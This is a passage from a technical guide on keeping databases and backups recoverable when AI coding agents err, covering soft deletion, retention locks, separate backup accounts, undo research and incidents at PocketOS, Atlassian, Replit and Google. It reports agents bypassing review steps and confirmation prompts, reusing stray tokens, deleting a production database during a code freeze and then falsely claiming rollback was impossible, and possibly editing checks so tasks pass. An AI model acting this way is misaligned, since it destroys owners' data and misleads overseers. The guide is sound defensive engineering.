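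The choice between switching to the old copy and repairing the live database depends largely on whether there is less damage to repair or fewer good writes since the error to re-add. For one wrong column or one deleted label, copying the old data into the live database is clearly better. If an agent has damaged hundreds of tables and the engineers noticed within ten minutes, they should promote the old copy and then add the few good writes from those ten minutes. InCommon recovered in much this way. Engineers who do this should keep the damaged database until they finish, because it is the easiest place to find the writes made after the error.

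## How can recovery copies be kept out of an agent's reach?

If an agent's login to the shop's live database also opens the backups, the agent can damage the database and delete the backups too. An agent working with the permissions of the operator who manages the shop's cloud account can switch off any protection the operator could. How well a recovery copy is protected therefore depends on what the operator would have to do to destroy it, which might be typing "yes" or fetching a tape from a warehouse.

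### Prompts and deletion protection

A confirmation prompt takes almost no effort and can stop a person who has picked the wrong database, but an agent can supply the expected answer. In a discussion of the PocketOS deletion on Brian Lovin's website, the commenter andy81 writes that "Agents will happily automate away intentional friction like a confirm prompt", and argues for tighter permissions instead.

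Leib quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asking for confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. An agent can usually look up the name, so typing it wouldn't be enough. A text message to the operator's phone would work better, but someone would have to answer it for every nightly clean-up job. An email would be weaker if the agent can read the operator's inbox.

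Railway's own agent collects destructive changes for the user to review and applies them only when the user deploys them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported a loss that hadn't happened. Railway pointed out in an automated reply that the screenshots showed the volume's removal as "Discarded". The review step doesn't protect against agents that bypass it, such as the one at PocketOS, which called the API directly.

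A vendor can also remove the dangerous command. According to Madden, Prisma 8 has no reset command and no longer uses a scratch database, so an agent can't wipe a live database by specifying it as the scratch database.

Deletion protection is a setting that, when on, makes the control plane reject requests to delete a resource such as a database server. After losing his course platform, Grigorev turned it on in both AWS and Terraform, but he notes that someone can still remove both protections from the command line. An agent with his permissions could turn the setting off with one request and delete the database with another.

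Deletion protection is still worth having because it is usually free and catches an agent that doesn't know what it is deleting. If `terraform destroy` includes a live database by mistake, the request fails with an error, and the agent or its user may stop to check why. The shop could also deny the agent permission to change the database's settings, although an agent that manages infrastructure often needs that permission for ordinary work. Deletion protection doesn't stop an agent from running a `DELETE` inside the database.

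### Soft deletion and lazy deletion

Soft deletion marks data as deleted and hides it, but destroys it only after a set delay. Google calls this the first layer of defence against data loss, ahead of backups, and distinguishes three places where the data can be kept during the delay.

| Where the deletion waits | Who can reverse it | Main protection against |
|---|---|---|
| A trash folder | The user | The user's own mistakes |
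| The application (soft deletion) | Support staff and administrators | Mistakes by the application's developers |
| The storage system underneath (lazy deletion) | The storage provider | Mistakes by the provider's own developers |

The shop could build soft deletion into its website by adding a `deleted_at` column to the customer table. When a customer closes an account, the website's code writes the date in that column, and its other queries skip any row with a date there. A nightly job removes rows whose date is more than 30 days old. But only the website's code follows this rule, so an agent with direct access to the database can send `DELETE FROM customers` and remove the rows immediately. The agent could also run the nightly job with the delay set to zero.

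With lazy deletion, the application loses access to the data at once, but the provider keeps it for up to a few weeks. A customer's agent can't shorten that period unless the provider lets customers do so. The company that runs the storage has less protection from its own agents. In NetApp's storage software, for example, a deleted volume goes into a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default, according to NetApp's *How to use the Volume Recovery Queue*. Administrators can recover volumes from the queue but can also purge them early.

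Google found that the most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who didn't know the existing code but were working on deletion features, especially large batch jobs. Many coding agents fit that description quite well. Google recommends interfaces that make it hard for new code to bypass soft deletion. Its storage service Blobstore doesn't let client programs delete data directly, and soft deletion has prevented serious data losses for those clients multiple times.

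A version history isn't always a substitute for a separate recovery copy. At Google, it rarely helped after accidental deletions, partly because some systems, unlike Dropbox, delete an item's earlier versions along with the item.

Common delays before permanent deletion are 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. Google sees little reason to go beyond 60, because most hijacked accounts and data integrity problems are reported or detected within that time. Long delays are expensive for systems that create a lot of short-lived data. With a 60-day delay, a service that creates and deletes a terabyte of temporary files every day would hold 60 terabytes of deleted files.

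Delays also conflict with duties to erase personal data. A customer who closes an account may have a legal right to have their data erased, and European law requires this "without undue delay". Google says long lazy-deletion periods are impractical for systems that must guarantee destruction within a reasonable time. Many systems therefore need a way to delete data immediately and permanently, and an agent or script can use it by mistake.

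### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, lost 883 customer sites this way (Atlassian, 2022). Jira now included the functions of an older app called Insight, and Atlassian wanted to delete that app wherever customers had installed it. One team asked another to run an existing deletion script, but supplied the IDs of customers' entire sites instead of the app's IDs. The deletion API accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever they referred to without a warning.

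Three checks missed the error:

1. The reviewers looked at which API the script called and how, but not at the identifiers.
2. A test in staging couldn't reveal the mistake because those identifiers didn't exist there.
3. A first run on 30 live sites worked perfectly, because its list dated from before the misunderstanding and had the right identifiers.

The script's next run started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and finished at 08:01. The 883 sites belonged to 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script had used a standard procedure. A customer opened the first support ticket at 07:46, but staff took another 67 minutes to connect it with the script.

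The script also had two modes. One marked data for deletion, so staff could still recover it. The other deleted data permanently, which Atlassian needed for compliance, according to an explanation in TechRadar by its chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath. In a statement quoted by iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, Viswanath said the team had used "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". If the team had used the recoverable mode, the wrong IDs would probably have caused a much shorter outage.

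Atlassian had immutable backups, which nobody could change, and could restore any of its databases to a chosen moment in the previous 30 days. But each database held the data of many customers, most of whom were still working, and rolling it back would have undone their work too. Engineers therefore had to extract and restore each deleted site's data separately, and they had a procedure for doing this for one site but not for hundreds.

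| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Create a new site with new identifiers | Re-create the old records with the old identifiers |
| Steps | About 70 | Over 30, many in parallel |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |

The first method was slow because other systems, including apps from outside vendors, had stored the old identifiers, and engineers had to replace them all. Restoring everyone this way would have taken three weeks. Engineers proposed the second method on 9 April, and the last customers were back by 18 April, up to 14 days after the deletion. Customers lost at most five minutes of data, though 57 of them needed some additional repair to keep the loss that small.

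The script had also erased the site administrators' contact details. Customers couldn't use the normal support form either, because it required the address of an existing site. An organisation should therefore keep whatever it needs for a recovery, such as contact lists and instructions, outside the system it may have to recover.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites and promised to always soft-delete data first. It also promised to test the reversal of each such operation beforehand, and to try the operation on its own sites before moving on to customers in stages. That November, Atlassian reported that fewer of its services could now delete anything. It was also preparing to suspend each site for 14 days before deleting it. Users would lose access at once, so they would notice a mistake while it could still be reversed.

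### What Railway changed after April 2026

Until August 2025, deleting a volume on Railway was final. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) then introduced a 48-hour grace period in which the user could restore the volume with one click. The grace period didn't cover deletions made through the API, so PocketOS didn't get one. Neither did the user in *Postgress volume lost*, who had deleted the wrong one of two conflicting volumes 11 days earlier.

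Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and gave the PocketOS case as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

| Action | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a volume on the website | 48 hours to restore it | The same |
| Delete a volume through the API | Immediate | 48 hours to restore it |
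| Wipe a volume and keep it | Immediate | Immediate |

The last row describes a serious gap. In May 2026, a user who had accidentally replaced a database volume asked for help in the thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). Railway replied that a deleted volume had the grace period, but that there was "no path forward" if the user had wiped the volume instead. Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An agent trying to get an empty disk could reasonably choose either to delete the volume or to wipe it.

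The grace period is also short. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, the period ends at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before anyone is back in the office. The shop would soon notice that its live database was gone, but might not notice the loss of a volume of old invoices. Railway emails the user a link to restore the volume, but someone has to read the email before the period ends.

The delay has caused problems for users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous user complained that a deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit and prevented a new installation. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon repeated a deletion several times because the API reported success but the volume stayed in the list. The volume was still listed because the 48-hour delay had not ended. An agent could easily make the same mistake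 and look for a more drastic command, so the API's reply to a deletion request should mention the delay.

### Limits on how much a program can delete

A grace period helps only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. Google suggests an alert that triggers when the total rate of deletions across all users reaches ten times its 95th percentile, the level it stays at or below 95% of the time. Google's engineers are often reluctant to set up such an alert because the rate for any single user varies so much, but the total is steadier.

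Suppose that in 95% of hours, the shop deletes no more than six customer records. The alert should then go off at more than 60 deletions in an hour. A faulty job that deletes ten records a minute would trigger it after about six minutes. But a job that deletes 50 an hour would never trigger it and would empty a 50,000-record table in about six weeks.

If an agent deletes all the customers in one statement, the alert comes too late to stop it, but a cap makes the system refuse to delete more than a set number of items. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. A cap of 50 sites per run would have allowed the first run of 30 and stopped the second after just over a minute, before the first customer complained.

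An agent that runs into a cap may split the job into smaller runs, so the limit should count all deletions by the same login over a day. The server should enforce it, because the agent could edit a limit in its own script. A limit can still miss large losses if it counts the wrong thing. A cap on rows doesn't restrict `DROP TABLE` unless the server also counts the rows in the table, and even a cap of one volume a day would have allowed the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent deleted only one. Caps also slow legitimate work. At 50 sites per run, Atlassian would have needed 18 runs for its list.

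### A separate account for the copies

The protections so far leave the backups in the same account as the live data. *Who Deleted the Backups?* (2026), a fictional case by Synergetic Solutions, which runs emergency exercises for companies, shows the danger. A payroll company's recovery plan depends on daily snapshots kept for 14 days, but its single administrator role can delete them. Someone who has obtained that role deletes every snapshot and encrypts the database, and the first alert comes 11 minutes after the snapshots are deleted.

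The shop could keep its copies in a second cloud account with different administrators and no login that the agent can use. If the live account sends its backups there with a key that can also delete files, an agent that finds the key can delete the old backups. It is safer for the second account to fetch the backups itself with a key that can only read the live data, because the live account then holds no key to the backup storage for the agent to find.

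An agent with full control of the live account could still interfere in other ways:

- It can block the second account's access, so that no new backups arrive.
- It can damage the live data, and each later backup then contains the damage. If nobody notices, the good copies eventually expire.
- It can delete the encryption key if the backups depend on one in the live account. They would survive but be unreadable.

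The shop therefore needs an alert in the second account for missing backups, and it should keep the encryption key there too. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* lists storage at $0.015 per gigabyte a month, so 30 daily exports of 5 gigabytes each would cost $2.25 a month, plus transfer charges. For a small company, managing a second set of logins is probably more of a burden than paying for the storage.

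Railway's guide says that only exports stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. But its instructions tell the user to create storage for them in the same project, though they also allow storage outside Railway. Outside storage is the better choice for anyone worried about an agent.

Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, along with copies in S3, where earlier versions remain if someone deletes a file. Every night, a program also restores the latest backup to a new database, checks that it can read the data, and then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. The process takes 20 to 30 minutes and would have protected him from the original `terraform destroy`. He says only that he is considering a separate account for his new project, so an agent with his full AWS permissions could presumably still delete all of these copies.

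Owners can instead give the agent fewer permissions than its user has, if the provider allows it. The data warehouse company Snowflake introduced such a limit for general use in September 2026. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), an agent can do only what both the user's roles and the limit allow. An analyst who can delete tables could use an agent that can only read them. The limit applies only when an agent is active, so it may not restrict an agent that finds the analyst's password and connects like an ordinary program.

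Railway offers less protection. A forum answer in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* says that Railway has no read-only tokens, and advises telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had such instructions. Railway also warns that its access groups, which limit the projects people can see, don't change what a workspace token can reach. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway server that offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That may be true of the server, but an agent that also has a shell could still find an old token on the disk, as happened at PocketOS.

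### Locks that nobody can shorten

The second account still has an administrator, who might one day run an agent there too. A retention lock stops even that person from deleting a copy before a set date. Amazon's S3 storage has one called Object Lock, with two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock, so an agent with the operator's permissions may be able to as well. In compliance mode, nobody can override the lock or shorten its period, not even the account's owner. Microsoft's Azure has a similar lock for stored files.

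Suppose the shop writes its backup to S3 each night with a 30-day lock in compliance mode. If an agent with full permissions sent an ordinary deletion request, S3 would hide the file behind a marker, but the locked version would remain, and the shop could remove the marker. If the agent uploaded garbage under the same name, S3 would store it as a new version and keep the old one. The agent could also turn off the nightly job or set a shorter lock for future backups, but neither change would affect existing copies.

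AWS's documentation gives one way to remove a locked file early, by closing the whole account. The shop should therefore keep its locked backups in the separate account, where the agent can't request a closure.

The lock also prevents useful deletions. The shop has to pay for each copy until its lock expires, even if the copy is corrupt or someone made it by mistake. An agent can lengthen a lock, so a wrong date could commit the shop to years of storage charges. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, the shop can't remove it from a locked backup. It can keep the lock short and maintain a list of erased customers, so that it can delete their data again after a restore. A lawyer would need to judge whether that satisfies the law, but a 30-day lock is easier to defend than a ten-year one.

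### Copies on tape

A retention lock is software that the provider runs, so it can have bugs. No program can change a tape on a shelf until a person or a machine loads it.

Google used this protection in February 2011, when a storage bug emptied some Gmail accounts and Gmail's internal copies and safeguards couldn't restore the mail. After an alert on 27 February, engineers began the first large restore of live customer data from Google's tape system. They had simulated such a loss many times, so they could estimate how long the work would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and finished the remaining accounts within several hours of it.

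A fault in a disk driver is unlikely to affect tape drives too, so tape backups are useful even to a company with as many disks as Google. The restore was still slow for Gmail's users. Google says four days without data is perhaps too long, and now uses 24 hours as its starting point for deciding what counts as too long.

Tapes in a distant warehouse are safer than tapes in a machine that programs can operate, but they take longer to fetch. To recover from Google Music's 2012 data loss, engineers needed 1.5 petabytes of data from 5,337 tapes, which trucks had to bring from other sites.

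1. The engineers wrote a program to request 5,475 separate restores. Typing one request a minute would have taken more than three days.
2. The tape system took four hours to list the tapes, and the trucks took another eight to deliver them.
3. Technicians loaded the tapes by hand, which earlier exercises had shown to be hundreds of times faster than using the robots.
4. It turned out that the storage company had left out 1,862 tapes, and 17 others were bad. Google had stored enough redundant data on further tapes to replace the bad ones, but trucks had to fetch those too.

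Users got these tracks back after almost seven days, including two that the team spent on an unrelated emergency. A new tool, which Google had tested weeks earlier in its annual disaster exercise, helped the team find the right tapes.

The shop can get similar protection by alternating between two external disks. Each week, an employee connects one disk, copies the latest backup to it, disconnects it and takes it home. An agent on the computer could erase the connected disk, but not the one at the employee's home. If the agent did this just before the new copy was complete, the shop could lose about a week of data, so the disks are a last resort behind the nightly backups. They also need encryption, because a customer list kept at someone's home is easy to steal.

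## Can an agent's actions be made undoable?

A backup or a delayed replica covers the shop's whole database, so going back to it can erase customers' orders along with an agent's mistake. Several research groups have instead built programs that save what an agent is about to change, so that a user or the agent itself can reverse one step or the whole task.

The agent's workspace consists of the files and running programs it can change on its own machine. The program can take a snapshot of the workspace and restore it later. It usually can't do that with another company's service, so for each action there it records a compensating action, which is a request that reverses the original.

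### A file, a row, a server and an email

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to prepare a sale. The agent edits the home page in its workspace, lowers a product's price from €25 to €20 in the live database, rents an extra cloud server for the expected visitors, and emails 3,000 customers. An hour later the owner notices that the agent has started the sale a month early.

| Action | Does restoring the workspace undo it? | Compensating action | What remains |
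|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the home page file | Yes | None needed | Nothing |
| Lower the price | No | Set it back to €25 | Any orders placed at €20 |
| Rent a server | No | Delete the server | An hour's rent |
| Send the email | No | None, only a correction | 3,000 people have the message |

The owner can undo the file edit completely, and the price and the server almost completely. Nobody can undo the email.

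The program has to collect some of the information for compensating actions before the agent acts and some after. It must read the old price before the agent changes it, because afterwards the database holds only the new one. It can get the server's identifier only after the cloud provider has created the server. It also has to run the compensating actions in reverse order. If the agent added a customer and then an order for that customer, the program must delete the order first, because the foreign key prevents it from deleting a customer who has orders.

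Creating something is usually easier to undo than deleting it. If the agent had deleted a server, the opposite request would create an empty one, so the shop would also need a copy of the old disk to restore the data.

Compensating actions can themselves be destructive. Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's course platform while trying to remove duplicate resources it had created by mistake. With a log of the identifiers that AWS returned when the agent created the duplicates, it could have limited the clean-up to those resources.

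### Planarian: snapshots inside, compensating actions outside

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The system runs the agent's commands in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. It sends the agent's requests to outside services through a proxy, which can change them before forwarding them.

Planarian saves a restore point between two tool calls:

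1. It waits for any running calls to finish and blocks new ones.
2. It freezes the container's processes and saves their memory, normally only the parts that have changed since the last restore point.
3. It takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files.
4. It notes the agent's position in the sequence of outside requests, and unfreezes the processes.

To return to an earlier state, Planarian stops the container and sends the compensating actions for all requests made after it, newest first. It then restores the files and processes.

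The proxy exists only for SQL databases so far. When the agent sends a statement that changes data, the proxy adds one statement that saves the old rows and another that records which rows the change affected. All three run as a single transaction, so the database can't make the change without keeping the undo information. Planarian can then restore rows that the agent changed or deleted, and delete rows that the agent added.

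The proxy rejects any request that it can't compensate. In the example, Planarian could undo the file edit and the price change, but the proxy would block the email. Someone would have to write a rule for renting servers. An agent with a shell and the database password might still open its own connection and bypass the proxy, just as it could bypass the checks in Prisma.

To measure the overhead, the researchers recorded an agent's tool calls and replayed them with and without Planarian, which saved a restore point after each call. For two sets of tasks, they also tried a simpler method that makes a full copy each time.

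| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, with compensating actions | 3% | Not tested |

Planarian adds so little time partly because it can save a restore point while the agent waits for the language model's next answer. Database requests took 1.3 times as long, but they are a small part of each task. The experiments don't measure how many real mistakes undo would repair.

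The researchers measured the benefit in video games, where an agent could return to an earlier restore point after its character died. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without restore points, and 1.4 times as much in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. An agent also scored above this baseline when Planarian saved its game but never rewound it, possibly because saving changed the game's timing. The factor of 15 is therefore a poor guide to how much undo would help in office work.

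Planarian's guarantee also holds only if nobody else changes the data the agent works with. In a live shop, others often do, so before undoing a price change, the program would have to check that nobody has changed the price since, as a careful repair script does.

### Does undo help an agent finish its work?

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to return to an earlier state. Before each of the model's decisions, the system saves the workspace files and the agent's context. The context is the text the model works from, including the user's instructions, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls. When the agent is stuck, it picks a restore point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context to that point and adds the note.

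The researchers tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements on a hidden checklist. When the agent submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it hasn't met. A run counts as a failure if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

With GPT-5.4, an agent that carried on from its current state completed 62.2% of the tasks, while one with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. With two other harnesses, the success rate rose from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%. AgentRewind also did better than restarting each task with notes, and better than having a second model review every action before it ran. With GPT-5.4, the agent did markedly worse with that review than when it carried on without it.

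In one task, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and build a catalogue without changing six deliberately broken test files. A wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite those six files with valid images.

- The agent that carried on made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. It met 9 of 10 requirements.
- The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs. After 26 restarts, it met 8 of 10.
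- The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, went back to the moment before it ran the catalogue program and kept its repairs. It met all 10.

The researchers also switched off parts of AgentRewind to find out which ones mattered.

| What the system does when the agent goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, and adds the note | 87.8% |
| Leaves the context as it is | 65.9% |
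| Doesn't add the note | 51.2% |
| Leaves the files as they are | 43.9% |
| No going back at all | 62.2% |

Restoring the context without the files is worse than having no undo, probably because the context then no longer matches the disk. Leaving out the note is also worse than having no undo, since the agent can repeat its mistake. Planarian restores the files but keeps the whole context and adds information about the rollback. This resembles the setup that reached 65.9% here, so Planarian might benefit from rewinding the context too, although the systems differ in other ways.

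The MettleBench results may somewhat overstate AgentRewind's benefit, because the same team built the system and the benchmark, and many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers wrote, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more of the 89 tasks. Undo also doesn't rescue most failures. When the AgentRewind team continued 50 failed runs, each from the same point, simply carrying on rescued 8% of them and using AgentRewind rescued 30%.

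MettleBench also tells the agent that something is wrong, whereas an agent that empties a customer table and believes it has succeeded has no reason to undo the change. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so in the sale example it could undo only the change to the home page.

### Undoing one change and keeping the later ones

An owner who discovers a mistake late may want to undo it but keep everything the agent has done since. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that modify their own harness, including its prompts, settings and tools. In each of 300 tasks, the agent made one change, a second legitimate change followed, and a recovery method then had to undo only the first.

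| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo program written by a language model (EvoUndo) | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

If an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds on Monday and adds a useful tool on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's full snapshot resets the time limit but also removes the tool. Full snapshots were therefore certain to fail this test, even though they restored the old state exactly.

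Restoring a smaller snapshot that holds only the old time limit doesn't change the tool. But even a small snapshot can undo too much when both changes affect the same list. If the agent adds one filter to a list on Monday and another on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's list removes both. To undo only Monday's change, the recovery method has to find that filter in the current list and remove only that one.

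EvoUndo never succeeded on a task where the smaller snapshot failed. Sah and colleagues intend it for changes where there is no simple old value to restore, but they haven't shown that it works better than the snapshot on those changes.

In another experiment, they asked a model, gpt-oss-120b, to suggest improvements to a harness and write instructions for undoing each one. Of the 478 changes that worked, 197 (41%) came with undo instructions that failed the researchers' tests. The model repaired 180 of these instructions when given a wider range of undo commands and feedback from the tests. The model is weaker than today's best, but the result is still a reason to prefer a fixed program that saves the old values, as Planarian's proxy does, to a script the agent writes itself.

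Full snapshots would fail the same way in any system, because restoring everything always removes later changes. The smaller snapshots probably wouldn't keep their perfect score elsewhere, because Sah and colleagues tested them on a small set of data in memory and excluded external services. In a live database, other rows may depend on the one that the owner wants to undo, and customers may already have acted on it.

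### A deadline for every remote call

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command shell that turns plain-language requests into scripts. It would apply each command's changes directly to the disk and keep the old versions of the files in a separate layer for that command. A user could then undo a command from last week without undoing everything since. The shell could warn the user if a later command had changed the same file. Other conflicts are harder to detect. For example, if one command installs a package and a later command installs another package that depends on it, undoing the first command breaks the second package.

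NaSh would block network access unless the user allowed it, because a shell can't undo what happens on somebody else's server. For remote services, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that developers write an undo routine for each call where possible. The reply to every call would include the conditions for undoing it, such as a time limit. If a service relies on others to carry out a request, it would pass on the earliest of their undo deadlines.

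Suppose an agent books a delivery at 14:00. The delivery firm accepts cancellations until 18:00, but it has passed the job to a courier that accepts them only until 16:00, so the reply to the agent would give 16:00 as the deadline. The program running the agent could then remind the owner to check the booking by 15:30, or refuse calls that nobody can undo. A cancellation might still not return the money. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that lets a customer undo an action but not the payment for it.

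The NaSh paper presents a design but no experiments, and the design depends on thousands of companies writing undo routines for their services. But services that already delay deletions, such as Railway, could take an easy first step by including the deadline for undoing a deletion in their replies.

Little research so far has addressed how to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offered any form of rollback, whereas 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only restore an agent's own stored facts or reverse a half-finished task. Fewer still undo outside effects such as payments. Ding and colleagues don't claim the survey is exhaustive, and it counts research rather than products.

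Tools that can restore an agent's workspace to an earlier state are already available. Willison (2026), in *Fly’s new Sprites.dev addresses both developer sandboxes and API sandboxes*, describes a commercial environment for coding agents with built-in restore points. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) announces free tools from Columbia University that save, copy and restore an agent's whole computing environment.

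### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service that uses an agent to build applications and then hosts them. In July 2025 its agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. In a 19 July post, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible and said "it had destroyed all database versions". He added that this was wrong and the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Lemkin's post is better evidence of how he did it.

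The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already said a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin could have lost his data permanently by believing the agent. After a deletion, an owner should check the provider's documentation and the list of saved versions rather than rely on the agent's answer alone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to Fortune, he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

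According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, while the published application has its own production database. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a different form of undo for each.

| | Development database | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Who works with it | The developer and the agent | The published application |
| How the owner goes back | Rolls back to a checkpoint | Uses point-in-time recovery or a daily backup |
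| What else goes back | The files and the agent's memory | Nothing |
| How far back | To any checkpoint the agent created | 7 days by default with point-in-time recovery, up to 28 on some plans |

Replit users can try out a checkpoint before returning to it, according to Neon, which supplies Replit's databases. Neon creates a branch of the database as it was at that checkpoint, without copying all the data, and Replit loads the code and the agent's memory from the same moment.

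The separation would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss, and it means the agent's mistakes in development do little harm. But a rollback also removes the agent's memory of its mistake. AgentRewind's poor results without notes suggest that the user should tell the agent what went wrong before it tries again.

If a developer publishes a faulty change that damages production data, rolling back to a checkpoint won't repair the data, because a rollback doesn't affect the production database. The owner has to restore that database separately, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again. Replit warns that after a point-in-time restore, the owner can go further back but not forward. Someone who picks too early a time therefore permanently loses good data. Replit lets owners look at the old data before they restore it, a quick check that can prevent this mistake.

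### Changes that have already left the workspace

Suppose the agent that removed the shop's loyalty scheme works in a container with restore points. It has pushed its commit, and the pipeline has dropped the column of point balances from the live database. Restoring the container removes the commit from the agent's disk, but the commit is still in the shared repository, the thousand servers still run the new program, and the balances are still gone. If the system has also rewound the agent's context, the agent has no record of the push. Git may reject the agent's next push because the container's copy of the repository is out of date. If the agent then forces the push, it could remove colleagues' commits too.

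A restored workspace can lose its files again. Suppose an agent deletes the price list from a synced folder, and the deletion reaches the cloud. If the owner restores only the file, the sync client treats it as new and uploads it, which restores it on every device. But restoring a snapshot of the whole machine also restores the client's record of what was last in sync, which shows the price list both on the machine and in the cloud. Since the file is now missing from the cloud, the client treats this as a deletion on another device and deletes the restored copy. The owner can prevent this by taking the machine offline before restoring it, then copying the file to a folder that doesn't sync.

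Compensating actions have an advantage here because they are ordinary new changes, so they spread the same way the error did. When the proxy sets the price back to €25 on the primary, the correction also reaches the replicas and the search index, usually within seconds.

The correction doesn't undo sales the shop has already made at the wrong price. Once the warehouse has packed the parcels and the bank has moved the money, the shop has to arrange a refund or return with each customer.

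It is safer to delay an action that will be hard to reverse. Guo and colleagues mention systems that hold back an agent's outside effects so that the user can still cancel them, but these systems can't recall an effect once they have released it. If the shop had kept the 3,000 emails in an outbox until the owner approved them, the owner could have cancelled the sale by deleting the unsent messages. But an agent that needs a customer's reply before it can continue would also have to wait for the owner's approval.

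## Which method contains which error, and how soon must it be noticed?

A replica with an eight-hour delay can't help with an error noticed after nine hours, but a month-old backup may still hold the lost rows. The choice of method therefore depends on how long errors usually go unnoticed. The best evidence comes from software bugs, because nobody has measured this properly for AI agents.

### Nineteen recoveries and a month of missing songs

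Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most common user-visible losses were deletions and broken references (records that point to data that no longer exists), caused by software bugs. The hardest cases involved slow damage or deletion that was discovered weeks or months late. The sample is small and comes from one company, but few organisations have published anything comparable.

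Google has published an account of a data loss at Google Music in 2012. The service kept a record for each track, with a reference to the audio file. When a user deleted a track, a series of programs removed the metadata and then the audio, because Google's privacy policy requires it to erase deleted data within a reasonable time. As the service grew, Google rewrote these programs to run faster.

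| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February | The new version runs for the first time and removes metadata. Nothing seems wrong, so Google lets the next stage delete the audio |
| 6 March | A user reports that the player skips tracks that used to work. Engineers suspect a streaming problem |
| 7 March | An engineer finds that a track's reference to its audio is missing, and that the deletion programs removed it |
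| 8 March | A count shows about 600,000 wrongly removed references, affecting 21,000 users |
| 13 March | Users can play the 436,223 tracks that Google recovered from tape |

The first report came 29 days after the first wrong deletion. Affected users had lost an average of about 29 tracks, which is easy to miss in a large music collection.

The program deleted the wrong tracks when a stage of the deletion started before the earlier stages it relied on had finished. As the data grew, the earlier stages took longer, and attempts to speed up the process made it more likely that a later stage would start too soon. The engineers at first wrongly blamed a storage service for supplying bad data. They had switched the deletion programs off, but were under pressure to switch them on again because other users were waiting for Google to erase tracks they really had deleted.

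About 161,000 of the lost tracks, or 27%, had never reached a tape. Having users' devices upload their own tracks again took more than a week. Any method that copies data at intervals misses what was added since the last copy, but a database's log doesn't, because it records each row when a program adds it.

A replica with an eight-hour delay would have repeated the first deletions four weeks before anyone complained. A 35-day log archive would still have covered them on 8 March, with four days to spare.

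### Looking for damage before users find it

Google detects errors sooner by using validators, programs that regularly check whether stored data is still consistent. Within 24 hours, Gmail's validators detect bugs that make its data inconsistent. Google Drive has a validator that compares the files listed in folders with the files in storage. In 2013 it repaired a mismatch automatically, so the engineers could wait until Monday to fix the underlying bug.

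At Gmail's scale, validators use a significant share of the service's computing power, and the largest one completes only a tenth or less of its work each day. Engineers also stop paying attention to a validator that fails after every harmless change, so Google advises checking only for faults that would be devastating to users.

Google thinks most small teams can't afford a full validation system, but the shop could start with a few queries. Every hour, a program could check that all the expected tables exist, that none has lost more than 1% of its rows since the last check, and that every order belongs to an existing customer. The program needs only a read-only login. It should run where the agent can't edit it, because the agent might otherwise change the check to make its task pass.

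### How quickly do people notice an agent's error?

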